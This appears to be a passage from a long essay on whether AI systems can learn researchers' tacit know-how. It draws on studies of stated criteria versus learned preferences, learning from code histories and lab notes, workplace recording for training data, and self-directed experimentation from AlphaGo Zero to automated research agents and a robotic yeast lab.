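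So a formula that copies an expert's judgments can do better than the expert, even if the expert never states a rule. But Goldberg's method removes only inconsistency. If a clinician always gave too much weight to one scale, the formula would too. The method also needed many similar cases and a ready-made list of what to measure. Neural networks have largely removed the need for the list, because they can find useful features in raw text or images. The need for similar cases is harder to avoid in research, where the most valuable decisions often concern something nobody has tried.

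Learning from examples also leaves the know-how unstated. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, a paper that also promotes their own computer memory. They revisit an argument between Polanyi and Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI. Polanyi thought that people need a tacit sense of where a solution lies before they can look for it. Simon replied that they need only a way to generate candidates, a test to recognise the right one, and rules of thumb to guide the search. AlphaProof, a system that finds mathematical proofs, has a learned network that proposes steps and an exact checker that tests them. It supports Simon on the value of the test, but its search is guided by learned weights that nobody can state as rules of thumb. Chuma and colleagues think these weights now hold the tacit part.

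### How much do stated criteria miss?

In October 2026, Spangher, Huang and colleagues tried to measure how much of a human judgement is lost when a computer has to work from stated criteria (*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*). They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million existing human judgements of them, in seven fields including mathematics, software, journalism, fiction and academic research. The judgements included votes on answers to mathematics questions, decisions to accept or reject papers, and citations. They made 42 prediction tasks from this data and compared three models on each.

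The first model could use only verifiable features, which a program can check, such as whether a code change makes a failing test pass. The second could also use articulable criteria, which are written statements, such as "compares to appropriate baselines", that a language model scores each text against. The third, which they call the full model, was a small language model that they trained directly on the texts and the judgements, usually with the criteria scores as well. It could learn any patterns that helped, including ones that nobody had put into words.

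They scored each model by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen other one. Guessing scores 0.5, so the articulable share of what the full model can predict is

(criteria model's score − 0.5) ÷ (full model's score − 0.5).

For popular short stories on a Reddit forum, the criteria model scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Subtracting 0.5 from each score gives a share of 0.165 ÷ 0.292, or about 57%.

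Across whole fields, stated criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in software, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. Within peer review, they captured 64% for prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. When the criteria model and the full model disagreed about which paper in a group would be highly cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria model. Features that a program can check captured much less in some tasks, as little as 13%. Even in mathematics, automatic checks of correctness predicted which answer the person asking would accept little better than guessing.

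Language models also proposed many of the criteria after looking at examples, and then scored the texts. So the gap is partly between what a model can put into words about the examples and what it can learn by training on them. Spangher and colleagues conclude that further training can let a model predict more than it can express. This resembles the chick sexer, who decides correctly without being able to give the rule.

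Adding more criteria did not close the gap with the full model. For the Reddit stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and an endless search would reach only about 0.668, an estimate based on how rarely new criteria were still turning up. Better wording, stronger judges and other ways of combining the criteria did not close the gap either. Some of the gap may come from the full model using irrelevant clues, such as the time of day when someone posted a story. Correcting for such clues lowered its score on the stories towards 0.73, which makes the gap much smaller but does not remove it.

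Two people who read texts with large gaps found that many were clearly written, had a twist or seemed new. They could name these qualities but often struggled to elaborate. Novelty is especially hard to judge because a text is new only in comparison with everything else, and a judge given only the text and a sentence of instructions may not have enough information. The gap also tended to be larger where more people took part in each judgement. Spangher and colleagues interpret this as a sign of Collins's collective tacit knowledge, though they did not test for it directly.

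They do not claim that the whole gap is tacit knowledge. No specialist wrote criteria for the study, and an experienced reviewer might have supplied some of what was missing if questioned as patiently as the neonatal nurses were. Summarising examples in words can also be expected to lose some information. The percentages cover only what the full model could predict, so they don't show how much of the reviewers' judgement the full model itself missed. A model that predicts acceptance or citations has learned what a research community rewards, including its fashions and mistakes. Its predictions don't show that it can decide which experiment to run, because that judgement is made before there is any paper to read.

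### Does expertise need a body or a society?

Some philosophers think that finding the right criteria or enough examples would not solve the problem. Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, argued that human skill comes from having a body and dealing with the world. He and his brother Stuart argued that beginners follow rules but experts respond to a situation as a whole. If that is right, an engineer who asks an expert for rules will get a beginner's rules, and an expert system built from them will perform like a beginner.

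This is a strong argument against trying to write expertise down as rules, but a weaker one against systems that learn from examples, since they don't need the rules either. The point about bodies also matters more for some research skills than for others. A machine without hands cannot learn by feel how much grease to put on a thread, but it can receive exactly the same numbers from a loss curve as a person does. Dreyfus would need a further argument to show that only someone with a body can learn to interpret those numbers.

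Collins's main argument is about society. He and the philosopher Martin Kusch distinguished actions that people can do the same way every time, which machines can take over, from actions whose proper form depends on a changing social setting. Their example of the second kind is writing a genuine love letter. Studies of food-safety inspectors by Daniel Ho and others illustrate that written rules don't remove the need for shared understanding. Inspectors applying the same code to identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time. Reviewing one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

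If Collins is right, no fixed list of criteria will permanently capture what a field counts as a convincing control. A machine might still track the standard by learning from the community's decisions. Spangher and colleagues took a small step in that direction by training a full model on older papers and testing it on newer ones. Collins could answer that such a model relies on the community's judgement and will fall behind unless its members keep supplying new decisions. In that case, machines could use collective knowledge without having it themselves. That might be enough to do good research while people still set the standards, but it would help less if machines took over most of the field.

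Budding argues that language models can hold tacit knowledge themselves, using a definition that the philosopher Martin Davies proposed in 1990. On this definition, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if something inside it does the work of the rule, although the rule isn't written there for anyone to read. Davies set three conditions:

1. Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs must be about something.
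2. Causal systematicity: when several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, a single internal mechanism must be responsible for all of them. A network that has memorised every answer separately fails this condition.
3. Syntactic structure: inputs with the same meaning must have some property in common that sets off the shared mechanism.

Davies thought that neural networks failed the third condition. A network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two representations may have no property in common. Budding replies that they don't need to be exactly the same. Language models represent similar meanings by similar sets of numbers, and this similarity can be enough to trigger the same mechanism.

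Budding's main evidence is an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who found where a model stored certain facts and altered the weights there. After they changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, for example, the model gave the new location even when they reworded the question. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, the change would have affected only one of them. Budding calls the evidence preliminary and leaves open whether these structures count as "knowledge" in any stronger sense.

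This answers the objection that a system without explicit rules can only have memorised its examples. It doesn't answer Collins, because he and Davies mean different things by "tacit". Davies's definition is about how a system stores what it has learned, while Collins's is about whether people can pass something on in words. People can say where the Eiffel Tower is, yet a model may hold that fact tacitly by Davies's definition. The same kind of internal structure could hold a researcher's sense of when to distrust a result, but only if the model had a chance to learn it in training.

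## Can an AI learn know-how from the records researchers leave?

Papers are the easiest research records for AI developers to get, but they leave out much of what a learner would want to know. They seldom mention the weeks a team spent on a design it later dropped, or why the team dropped it. Yang, Yin and Wu (2026) argue in *Discovery Foundation Models* that this omission is a problem for training. A negative result can save months of work, but nobody can judge its value from the final answer alone.

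Traces, the records made during the work, keep more of the process. When programmers save a change to shared code, a system such as Git stores which lines they changed and when, with a short message. Logs hold the settings and results of each run, including the bad ones. Lab notebooks contain observations and doubts written on the day of the experiment. Peer reviews show what other researchers found unconvincing, and chat and email hold some of the arguments about what to try next. A screen recording shows what someone looked at before deciding. But a code history may show that a team replaced its method one afternoon without showing why, and a recording of someone studying a graph doesn't show what they noticed.

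### Transcripts from the best workers

Some of the clearest evidence that a model can learn skilled practice from records comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support workers at a software company that was gradually introducing an AI assistant. The developers had trained the assistant on past customer conversations, labeled by outcome and by whether the worker was a top performer. It suggested replies during chats, and the workers could ignore them.

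Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Most of the gain went to newer and less skilled workers. With the assistant, workers with two months' experience did about as well as unassisted workers with more than six months' experience. The less skilled workers also began to write more like the most skilled, though nobody had to interview the most skilled about their methods. The most skilled workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

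Support work suits this approach well. A company has a huge number of short, similar conversations, and it soon finds out whether each one solved the problem. Research offers far fewer similar cases and much slower feedback.

### From code changes to research decisions

The basic method for learning from a record of choices is imitation learning. Suppose a project's records show that the team introduced a new training objective, tested it on a standard dataset, then compared results with and without one part of the objective. The developer shows a model the first decision and asks it to predict the second, then adjusts the model's weights to make the team's actual decision more likely. The developer then reveals that decision and asks for the third, continuing to the end of the project before repeating the process with other projects.

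If p is the opening instruction, a₁ to a_T are the decisions and π is the probability the model gives to a decision, training tries to minimise

loss = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | p, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over every decision in the history. A decision that the model thought certain adds nothing to the loss. One that it gave a 50% chance adds 0.69, and one that it gave a 1% chance adds 4.6, so training mostly corrects the model where the researchers surprised it. Pretraining on ordinary text works the same way.

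Getting the lists of decisions is harder. For *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (October 2026), Gong, Gu and colleagues built ResearchTrails, a dataset drawn from the code histories behind papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They started with about 15,000 papers from 2022 to 2025 and found matching public code for about 5,000. They removed projects that had fewer than five saved changes or less than 30 days of history before the paper came out, and projects with hardly any messages that seemed to concern research. That left 677 projects, and 599 of them, about 4% of the original papers, yielded a usable history. Presumably many teams publish their code only after they have finished it and cleaned it up.

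Programmers call each saved change a commit. Many commits are housekeeping, and one decision may take several. For example, a decision to try a different design for a component might produce one commit that changes the component, another that edits the training script and a third that adds a chart of results. A language model read each history in order and gave every commit a label, such as irrelevant, part of an earlier decision or the start of a new one. It could set unclear commits aside until later ones made their purpose clear. It labelled 57% of the commits irrelevant. For each decision, the model had to quote the supporting code, and the system discarded any quotation that did not exactly match the stored history.

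The result was 13,271 decisions, with a median of 15 per project. About half changed the experiments, 39% changed the method, and 9% were ablations, which test how much a component or setting matters. Researchers kept 76.3% of the decisions to the end of the recorded history, abandoned 11.5% and replaced 12.1%. A reader of the final paper might never hear about the abandoned and replaced decisions, which make up nearly a quarter of the total.

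Researchers on one of the projects tried to speed up image models by merging similar pieces of an image. On 27 January 2024, they let any piece that was not itself being merged away absorb others. A day later, they allowed only a selected few to do so. A month later, they tried a wider pool again, then went back to the restricted one.

### Do histories teach more than papers?

Gong and colleagues tested this by giving a model the first one, two or three decisions of 134 projects and asking it to predict the next. Another model scored each prediction out of 4, with up to 2 points for concerning the same part of the project as the real decision and up to 2 for proposing the same kind of action. In some conditions the predicting model also received help from 19 other projects, either as whole histories or as a few pages of general advice that another model had written after reading the projects'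 records. Gong and colleagues call this advice "skills".

| Help given to the model | After 1 decision | After 2 | After 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.26 | 1.29 | 1.45 | 1.33 |
| Advice drawn from final papers | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.27 | 1.33 |
| Advice drawn from histories in shuffled order | 1.36 | 1.31 | 1.39 | 1.35 |
| The two most relevant histories | 1.36 | 1.46 | 1.50 | 1.44 |
| Advice drawn from histories | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.61 | 1.62 |

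Advice drawn from the histories beat advice from the final papers by 0.29 points on average. Advice from the papers helped when the model had seen only one decision, but made its predictions worse after that. Shuffling the decisions within each project before writing the advice removed almost all of the benefit. The shuffled histories contained the same decisions, including the abandoned ones, so most of the benefit must have come from their order, which shows what researchers tend to do next. A second judging model also ranked the advice from the histories first at every stage.

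The predictions were still not very close. To check the judge, Gong and colleagues had a model write deliberate near misses, each describing a related but different action on a related part of the project. These averaged 2.39, well above the best predictions, though the model that wrote them had seen the right answer.

Gong and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, in two stages, using 375 examples drawn from the first few decisions of 125 projects. The first stage was imitation learning with the loss above. The model kept assigning higher probability to the real decisions, but the decisions it wrote stopped improving after three passes through the data. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model proposed eight next decisions for each example. The judge scored each one for similarity to the real decision, and training favoured those that scored above the group's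 average. On projects the model had not seen, its score rose from 1.03 to 1.20 after the first stage and 1.51 after the second. A judge not used in training also found a clear improvement, from 1.22 to 1.64, so the gain did not come only from fitting one judge's scoring. Some of it may have come from learning what kind of statement counts as a decision in this dataset.

### Predicting researchers and doing research

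Similarity to what people did next measures how well a model predicts researchers. A model can score zero for an idea better than the team's own, and it gets full marks for a mistake the team also made. The scoring also ignores whether a decision lasted, although the researchers later dropped almost one in four of their decisions.

The advice drawn from the histories is also about predicting what a team will do. One rule is that a team with data but no way to score results will probably define a scoring method next. Another is to predict a small extension or replacement of the latest step when the rules conflict, and a third is not to predict whether the next decision will last. These rules are sensible for that purpose, but most researchers probably know them already, and they don't help anyone choose between two reasonable next steps.

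The scoring also leaves out specific values. Increasing the batch size (the number of examples a model processes at once) to 16 counts as the same decision as increasing it to 32. That makes sense for comparing strategies, but know-how often involves knowing the right amount, like how much grease to put on the thread in the sapphire experiment. Each prediction also followed a real team's earlier decisions. A model running its own project would have to build on its own choices, and a few odd ones could put it in a situation that no team in the records had faced.

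Gong and colleagues came closer to testing usefulness when they asked a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for help with research problems. In the two examples they show, patterns from the histories led the model to suggest finding out which component was at fault before trying a fix. The SmolLM3 engineers did much the same when they traced their seed bug. But Gong and colleagues compared only the model's suggestions, which doesn't show whether following them would have saved anyone time.

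### Learning taste from citations

A model can also learn from how a research community receives finished work. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) put together 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with one paper in each pair far more cited than the other. They then trained a model with reinforcement learning to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts.

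Their best model's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% that GPT-5.4 Thinking scored without such training. An answer counted only if the model gave the same one when the order of the papers was swapped. The trained model did just as well on papers from 2025, which were later than its training examples. Its accuracy at predicting which of two conference submissions reviewers had scored higher also rose, from 76.8% to 88.5%. A version trained only on computer science papers improved in mathematics and physics as well, though by less. The model might have been recognising well-known laboratories or popular topics, so Tong and colleagues tested it on pairs of papers linked to the same academic and pairs on closely matched topics. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points.

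Tong and colleagues then used a smaller judge of the same kind to train a model that proposes research ideas. The model read a paper and suggested several follow-up projects, the judge compared them in pairs, and training favoured the ideas that won most often. Three other language models chose the trained model's ideas over the untrained version's 81.5% of the time. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that had not learned from citations, the figure was 73%. Most of the improvement therefore came from using a language model as the judge, and teaching that judge from citations added a smaller amount.

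Nobody carried out any of the ideas, which Tong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) also trains a model on citations, but compares the model's ideas with ideas that researchers pursued towards the same goal. It too finds an improvement in estimated impact.

This evidence applies to one part of research taste, choosing problems, but not to experimental taste. Like Spangher and colleagues' predictions of citations, it concerns finished papers, so it doesn't show that a model can tell which untested idea will work. Important work is also sometimes slow to attract citations. Still, the results suggest that a model can learn a good deal about a field's collective standards without belonging to the field.

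### Notes that record doubt

Lab notebooks are written closer to the moment of decision than abstracts are, but they mix facts, doubts and plans. In *Notes2Skills*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a scientist who writes, "I am not sure the second read is reliable". They call it "uncertainty laundering" when an AI system turns this doubt into a firm instruction to discard the read. A system can also make the opposite error and treat a firm instruction to exclude bad data as just another opinion.

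Their system labels each relevant statement in the notes as a fact, a judgement or a suggestion, according to how firmly the author stated it. When it turns the notes into instructions for an agent, it includes each statement's label and original wording. Before the agent does anything drastic, such as cutting a recording short, a separate program checks that the notes authorise it and that the instrument data support it.

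Liu and colleagues tested this on 48 files from three sessions with a nanopore, a tiny hole through which scientists measure an electric current. The agent had to decide whether to keep each file, flag it for review, adjust the processing, cut it short or skip it. Its agreement with experts was measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With labels that people had checked, agreement in the three sessions was 0.71, 1.00 and 0.63, compared with 0.17, 0.09 and 0.63 for an agent that worked from the raw notes. The system therefore greatly improved agreement in the two sessions where the agent had been misled by the raw notes, but made no difference in the third, where most of the notes were firm statements.

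When a language model did the labelling, agreement dropped to 0.51 in one session and slightly below chance in the other two. In those two, the model found nearly all of the real instructions, but more than half of what it extracted wasn't an instruction. Three sessions are very few, and newer models may do better than the one tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. Still, the experiment shows that an AI system can have the right notes and misuse them because it misjudges how much the author meant. Liu and colleagues don't claim to recover expertise that the scientist never wrote down.

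### Recording people at work

Employers can create useful traces where none exist. In April 2026 Meta told staff in the United States that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and take occasional screenshots, to train AI models, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). The company wanted to capture basic computer use rather than research judgement. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) quotes an internal announcement that models already "excel at research and technical skills like coding" but struggle with things like dropdown menus.

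More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme. In late June an engineer discovered that people across the company could see the data, including private conversations, and Meta suspended the recording. A manager said in July that Meta had not trained its latest models on the data, while the company's technology chief called the data more useful than expected, according to NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*. Meta has published nothing that shows whether a model learned from the data.

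Other developers are collecting work that people have already done. *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) mentions reports that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs. IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI* describes brokers offering businesses six-figure sums for their internal records. One archive for sale held about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages belonging to Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026.

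AI companies' own records are a better source of research know-how than an airline's emails, because they include researchers' code histories, run logs and long discussions of what went wrong. *Don't Forget, You Have No Privacy at Work*, a post on the blog onlinesafety, reports that SpaceX told employees in August that it would train its Grok models on their data. There is no public information on whether any company has used such records to teach a model research judgement, or on how well it worked.

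Recording can also change what people write. The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026) describes growing pressure on staff to communicate in ways that let AI collect the information. Communicating this way could make relational know-how, which people could explain but haven't, much easier to find. But people who know their employer keeps every message may be less willing to write down a half-formed doubt or admit that they guessed at a setting.

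### The same behaviour for different reasons

Even a complete record of what people did may not show why they did it. A team that abandons a method may have seen it fail, run out of computing time or lost the student who understood it, and the code history could look the same in each case. Imitation learning cannot distinguish between explanations that predict the same recorded decisions. One model might learn to drop methods that fail a certain check, and another to drop methods after three weeks. If every failure in the records came at three weeks, both models would fit the records equally well. They would behave differently only in new situations, where researchers most need judgement.

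*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes recovering an expert's method from observation as an ill-posed inverse problem, because many different views of the world fit any limited set of observations. The ResearchTrails dataset does not try to solve this problem. Gong and colleagues told their labelling model never to invent intentions or failed experiments, which makes the dataset more trustworthy but leaves out most of the reasons for what researchers did.

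More varied records would help, since time limits and failed checks will not coincide in every project. A learner can also do without the true reason if the one it learns instead works in the situations it will meet. Human apprentices have the same problem, and they deal with it partly by asking questions and having an expert correct them. Weber and Taneja propose a similar method for AI, in which a professional corrects the system's drafts and the system stores each correction to guide later answers. They work for a company that builds such systems. Their pilot used at most 60 prompts in each condition and relied on another model for the scores, so it provides little evidence of how well the method works.

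### Tidied records and missing options

People also make their reasons sound neater afterwards. A paper can make a lucky accident look planned, and a model that learns from papers may learn a plan that never existed. Chat messages and notebooks written at the time are better, but they don't fully solve the problem. Feldon found that psychology researchers' explanations were largely inaccurate even when they gave them during the task.

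Code changes are harder to tidy than written accounts because they show what someone did. Hindsight can still affect how a model interprets them. Gong and colleagues gave the model that labelled commits for ResearchTrails each paper's title and abstract, to help it judge which changes were relevant. They told it not to infer decisions from the paper, and required evidence from the code. Even so, the model could have labelled an early experiment irrelevant because it had little to do with the paper's eventual topic.

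Ideas that nobody tried are a bigger gap. ResearchTrails includes abandoned work only if somebody wrote code for it. An experienced researcher may dismiss ten ideas in a casual conversation, and deciding quickly what not to try could be a large part of research taste. From the recorded choices alone, a learner can't tell whether the researcher rejected an alternative or never thought of it.

Recordings of meetings and chat would capture some of these rejections. Developers could also ask researchers to choose between several proposed experiments and record the options they reject. Each of Tong and colleagues' pairs includes a losing paper, but somebody thought that paper worth finishing, so the worst ideas are still missing. An AI system could also fill the gap by trying the rejected options in its own experiments.

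### Better than the people in the records?

A model that perfectly minimises the imitation loss will make the same choices as the people in the records, in the same proportions, including the mistakes. The second stage of training on ResearchTrails doesn't change this, because it rewards similarity to the same human decisions. The customer-support results also fit this pattern, since the assistant helped novices a great deal but did little for the people whose work it had learned from.

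Developers can get somewhat better results by training on the best people's records, as the makers of the support assistant did, if they can tell who the best people are. A model may also be more consistent than the person it copies, which is how Goldberg's simple formulas beat the clinicians. And it can combine records from far more projects than anyone could work on, so even if it only matched each specialist in their own field, it would have a wider range than any of them. In AI research, just matching the best human researchers would matter a great deal.

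A model could go further by learning from outcomes, because it would no longer have to treat what people chose as the right answer. Tong and colleagues' judge does this in a limited way by learning from citations, which still reflect other people's opinions. A model needs evidence from experiments to find out that the whole field is wrong about something.

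## Can an AI work it out by running its own experiments?

An AI system that runs its own experiments can learn things that the records don't contain. It can even discover know-how that no person has, as the manufacturers who remade Fogbank had to do.

Learning by trial works as a loop. Suppose an agent's task is to make a small language model train faster. The agent proposes a change to the training method, runs a training job with it, and measures how long the job takes to reach a given loss. If the time falls, the agent keeps the change; otherwise it goes back to the previous version. It can then store the lesson in notes that it reads before the next proposal, or the lesson can be trained into its weights through reinforcement learning.

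To learn from its own experiments, an agent has to be able to tell whether a change helped, and soon enough to try many changes. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Ideally, everyone agrees on what a good solution is, and a computer can check many solutions at once, in seconds. The result should closely follow the quality of the solution, and it should rank solutions rather than just pass or fail them.

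In practice, checkers sometimes reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways to correct for both kinds of error in training. This helps when answers are either right or wrong, but research results are often harder to classify.

### Go without human games

The best historical evidence that expert judgement can arise without human records is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that the AI company DeepMind announced in October 2017. An earlier version, AlphaGo, had learned partly from human games and beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself.

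Its neural network looks at a position and gives a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of who will win. Before choosing a move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, concentrating on the moves that look promising. This search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. After the game, training adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σₐ q(a) log p(a),

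plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the result of the game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's prediction of it. For each move a, p(a) is the probability the network gave and q(a) is the probability the search gave. The second term is the imitation loss again, except that the network imitates the program's own search instead of a person. A better network then makes the search better, which gives the network something better to imitate.

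After about three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. It had rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, and later played new variations of its own more often. But it was slow to learn "ladders", a way of capturing stones that human beginners learn early.

Some of this skill came from the search, but the network had also acquired something like intuition. Silver and colleagues trained a larger version for 40 days, then had its network play without looking ahead. The network alone was almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 using search and 176 graphics processors.

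They also trained a network of the same design on human experts' games. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day of starting to train. This supports the worry that a model can score badly on tests like Gong and colleagues' because its idea is better.

Go is an unusually easy case, though. The program had the exact rules, so it could simulate the consequences of any move without error. The rules also gave an exact score, and neither player had hidden information. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the reliance on a perfect model of the game as a limitation of the AlphaGo methods. According to *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that AlphaGo Zero was not a blank slate, because people had built knowledge into its design, and that it could not handle variations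 of the game without more training.

AlphaGo Zero's sample efficiency was also unimpressive. It played 4.9 million games, which would take a person playing ten a day more than 1,300 years. It could play that many because it took only about 0.4 seconds per move. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) reached about the original AlphaGo's level with only seven graphics processors and no search in training, but it took five months.

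Because each game took little computation, the program could also play enough of them to tell real improvement from luck. A new version of the network replaced the current best only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against it. A version that was no better would pass this test by luck about 2% of the time. With only 20 games, it would pass about 25% of the time, and the program would often have adopted changes that did nothing. Detecting an improvement half as large with the same confidence takes about four times as many trials.

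Mathematics shares much of what makes Go easy for AI systems, because a proof checker can test each step of an argument exactly. In autumn 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI had a version in the proof-checking language Lean a day later, according to its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). So AI systems can now go beyond what human experts had managed where results are easy to check. However, a proof checker can't be used to judge which theorems are worth proving, and most sciences have no equivalent for testing an idea.

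### Research agents that see their results

AI research lies between Go and laboratory chemistry. Its experiments run on computers and usually produce a number, but each can take minutes or weeks. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could learn from such experiments. In its system, one model proposes ideas in ordinary language, and the same model or another writes the code. The system runs the experiments in parallel and returns the scores to the model that proposed the ideas.

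The two tasks were training a small language model to a given loss as fast as possible and finding a better way to teach a model with 1.5 billion weights to solve mathematics problems.

At first, Si and colleagues kept the weights of the model proposing ideas fixed, so it could learn only from what it read. It proposed 50 or 80 ideas per round for ten rounds. From the second round on, it saw earlier ideas with their scores. It had to combine the successful ones in some of its new proposals and make others unlike any it had seen.

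On the mathematics problem, accuracy rose from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student on a Stanford course that set the same task reached 68.8%. The gap is small, and choosing the best of 500 ideas by their scores favours lucky ones. On the speed problem, training time fell from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but people competing on a public leaderboard had already cut it to 2.1 minutes.

GPT-5's best idea was clearly better when it could see the results of earlier experiments than when it proposed the same number of ideas without them. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon stopped improving, and only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas over more rounds. Sonnet did acquire some practical know-how, though it was very specific to this set-up. It found that a simpler version of the training method worked better and then tuned the settings, which produced the best mathematics result early on.

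Si and colleagues then tried to put the lessons into a model's weights by training a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, with reinforcement learning. The reward was each idea's experimental score, or zero if the idea failed to run. Over 40 rounds on the mathematics problem, the average score rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, but the best idea in each round did not get better. The average remained below the starting method's 48.0% because failed ideas counted as zero.

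The model had learned to favour safe ideas. On the speed problem, two simple changes accounted for 51 of its 128 ideas at the start and 119 at the end. Ideas that followed long reasoning were more likely to crash, so the model also learned to reason less. A researcher needs one excellent idea more than a hundred decent ones, but the training rewarded the average result. Si and colleagues tried penalising similar ideas and rewarding longer reasoning, saw no clear gains in the early rounds, and stopped.

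### A thousand papers to practise on

An agent that practises on two problems may learn to solve only those two. *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) therefore used AI agents to turn 1,000 AI papers into a collection of practice problems called Scientist World. For each paper, the agents reproduced the method, often on a smaller scale, and chose a way to score attempts and a set of rules. Other agents checked the result, and no person reviewed it.

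Lu and colleagues tested leading models on ten of the problems that were cheaper to run. When the models started from the paper's method, they improved on it in 84% of attempts. When they had only the problem and had to invent a method, they beat the paper's method in 74%. An attempt lasted 5.4 hours and included 25 experiments on average. The models had some advantages, since the original researchers had to find the problem and did not design their methods for the reduced version. Even so, this success rate on unfamiliar problems means the loop can work outside a couple of carefully prepared examples.

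Computing hours and the number of steps accounted for at most 2% of the variation in the agents' scores. An agent's approach seems to have mattered more than how long it worked, at least within the budget that all of them had.

The attempts also left about 6,400 hours of records, including the ideas that failed. Lu and colleagues used some of these records to train Qwen3-8B to propose ideas. They first trained it to imitate the reasoning and final ideas in 1,000 examples, then used reinforcement learning based on the already measured results of 1,500 ideas. To test the trained model's ideas, they had a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, carry them out on ten papers kept out of training.

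On their scale, 0 means matching the paper's method and 100 is the typical size of the leading models' gains or losses against it. The median score of Qwen's ideas rose from 41 before training to 84 after imitation and 106 after reinforcement learning. About two-thirds of the gain came from copying stronger models' work, and the rest came from reinforcement learning on the measured results. GPT-5.6 Sol's skill also contributed to every score, which may be why Qwen's ideas beat the papers' methods even before training.

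Lu and colleagues' result looks more encouraging than Si and colleagues' attempt at reinforcement learning, but the two are compatible. The typical idea improved in both studies. Lu and colleagues don't report whether the best ideas improved or whether the model began to repeat itself.

### Yeast, robots and people

In a physical laboratory, a person or a machine has to handle the materials. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that runs experiments on baker's yeast.

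Software looked for patterns in about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast, combined them with chemical measurements, and produced 1,933 hypotheses. Most of the hypotheses it tested concerned how an amino acid changes the yeast's resistance to a harmful substance. For each amino acid, the system picked the hypothesis with the strongest statistical support. Language-model agents then designed the experiment, chose the best of several versions of the plan, and turned it into instructions for machines.

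Robots mixed the liquids, grew the yeast for 20 hours, took samples and prepared them for an instrument that measures the chemicals inside cells. People checked every plan for safety, made the stock solutions and reference samples, sometimes carried plates between machines, and copied files between computers that were not connected. People had also worked out how to grow and sample yeast reliably before the AI system started, so much of the practical know-how was already built into the equipment.

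In the first seven experiments, the yeast's resistance changed in the predicted direction only twice. For instance, the amino acid arginine made caffeine more harmful, as expected. The chemical measurements helped explain some of the failures. Extra glutamate, another amino acid, did not build up inside the cells, so those experiments did not create the condition the hypothesis was about.

Glutamate was supposed to make yeast more vulnerable to formic acid, but it made the yeast more resistant. The system then searched the measurements for chemicals associated with resistance and chose aminoadipate, the highest-ranked one the laboratory had in stock. In the next experiment, aminoadipate partly protected the yeast from formic acid, by about 7% for each unit of concentration. Both substances are highly toxic to yeast on their own, which makes the size of the effect hard to interpret. The system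 also skipped an experiment on the amino acid proline after finding that it had already collected the relevant data as a control.

In this full cycle of the loop, a failed prediction led to a better one. But Brunnsåker and colleagues did not test whether the system became better at choosing experiments, and a test over so few rounds would not have shown much. Ross King, the senior author, told The Brighter Side of News in *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments* that people remain essential for setting research priorities and interpreting the wider significance of results.

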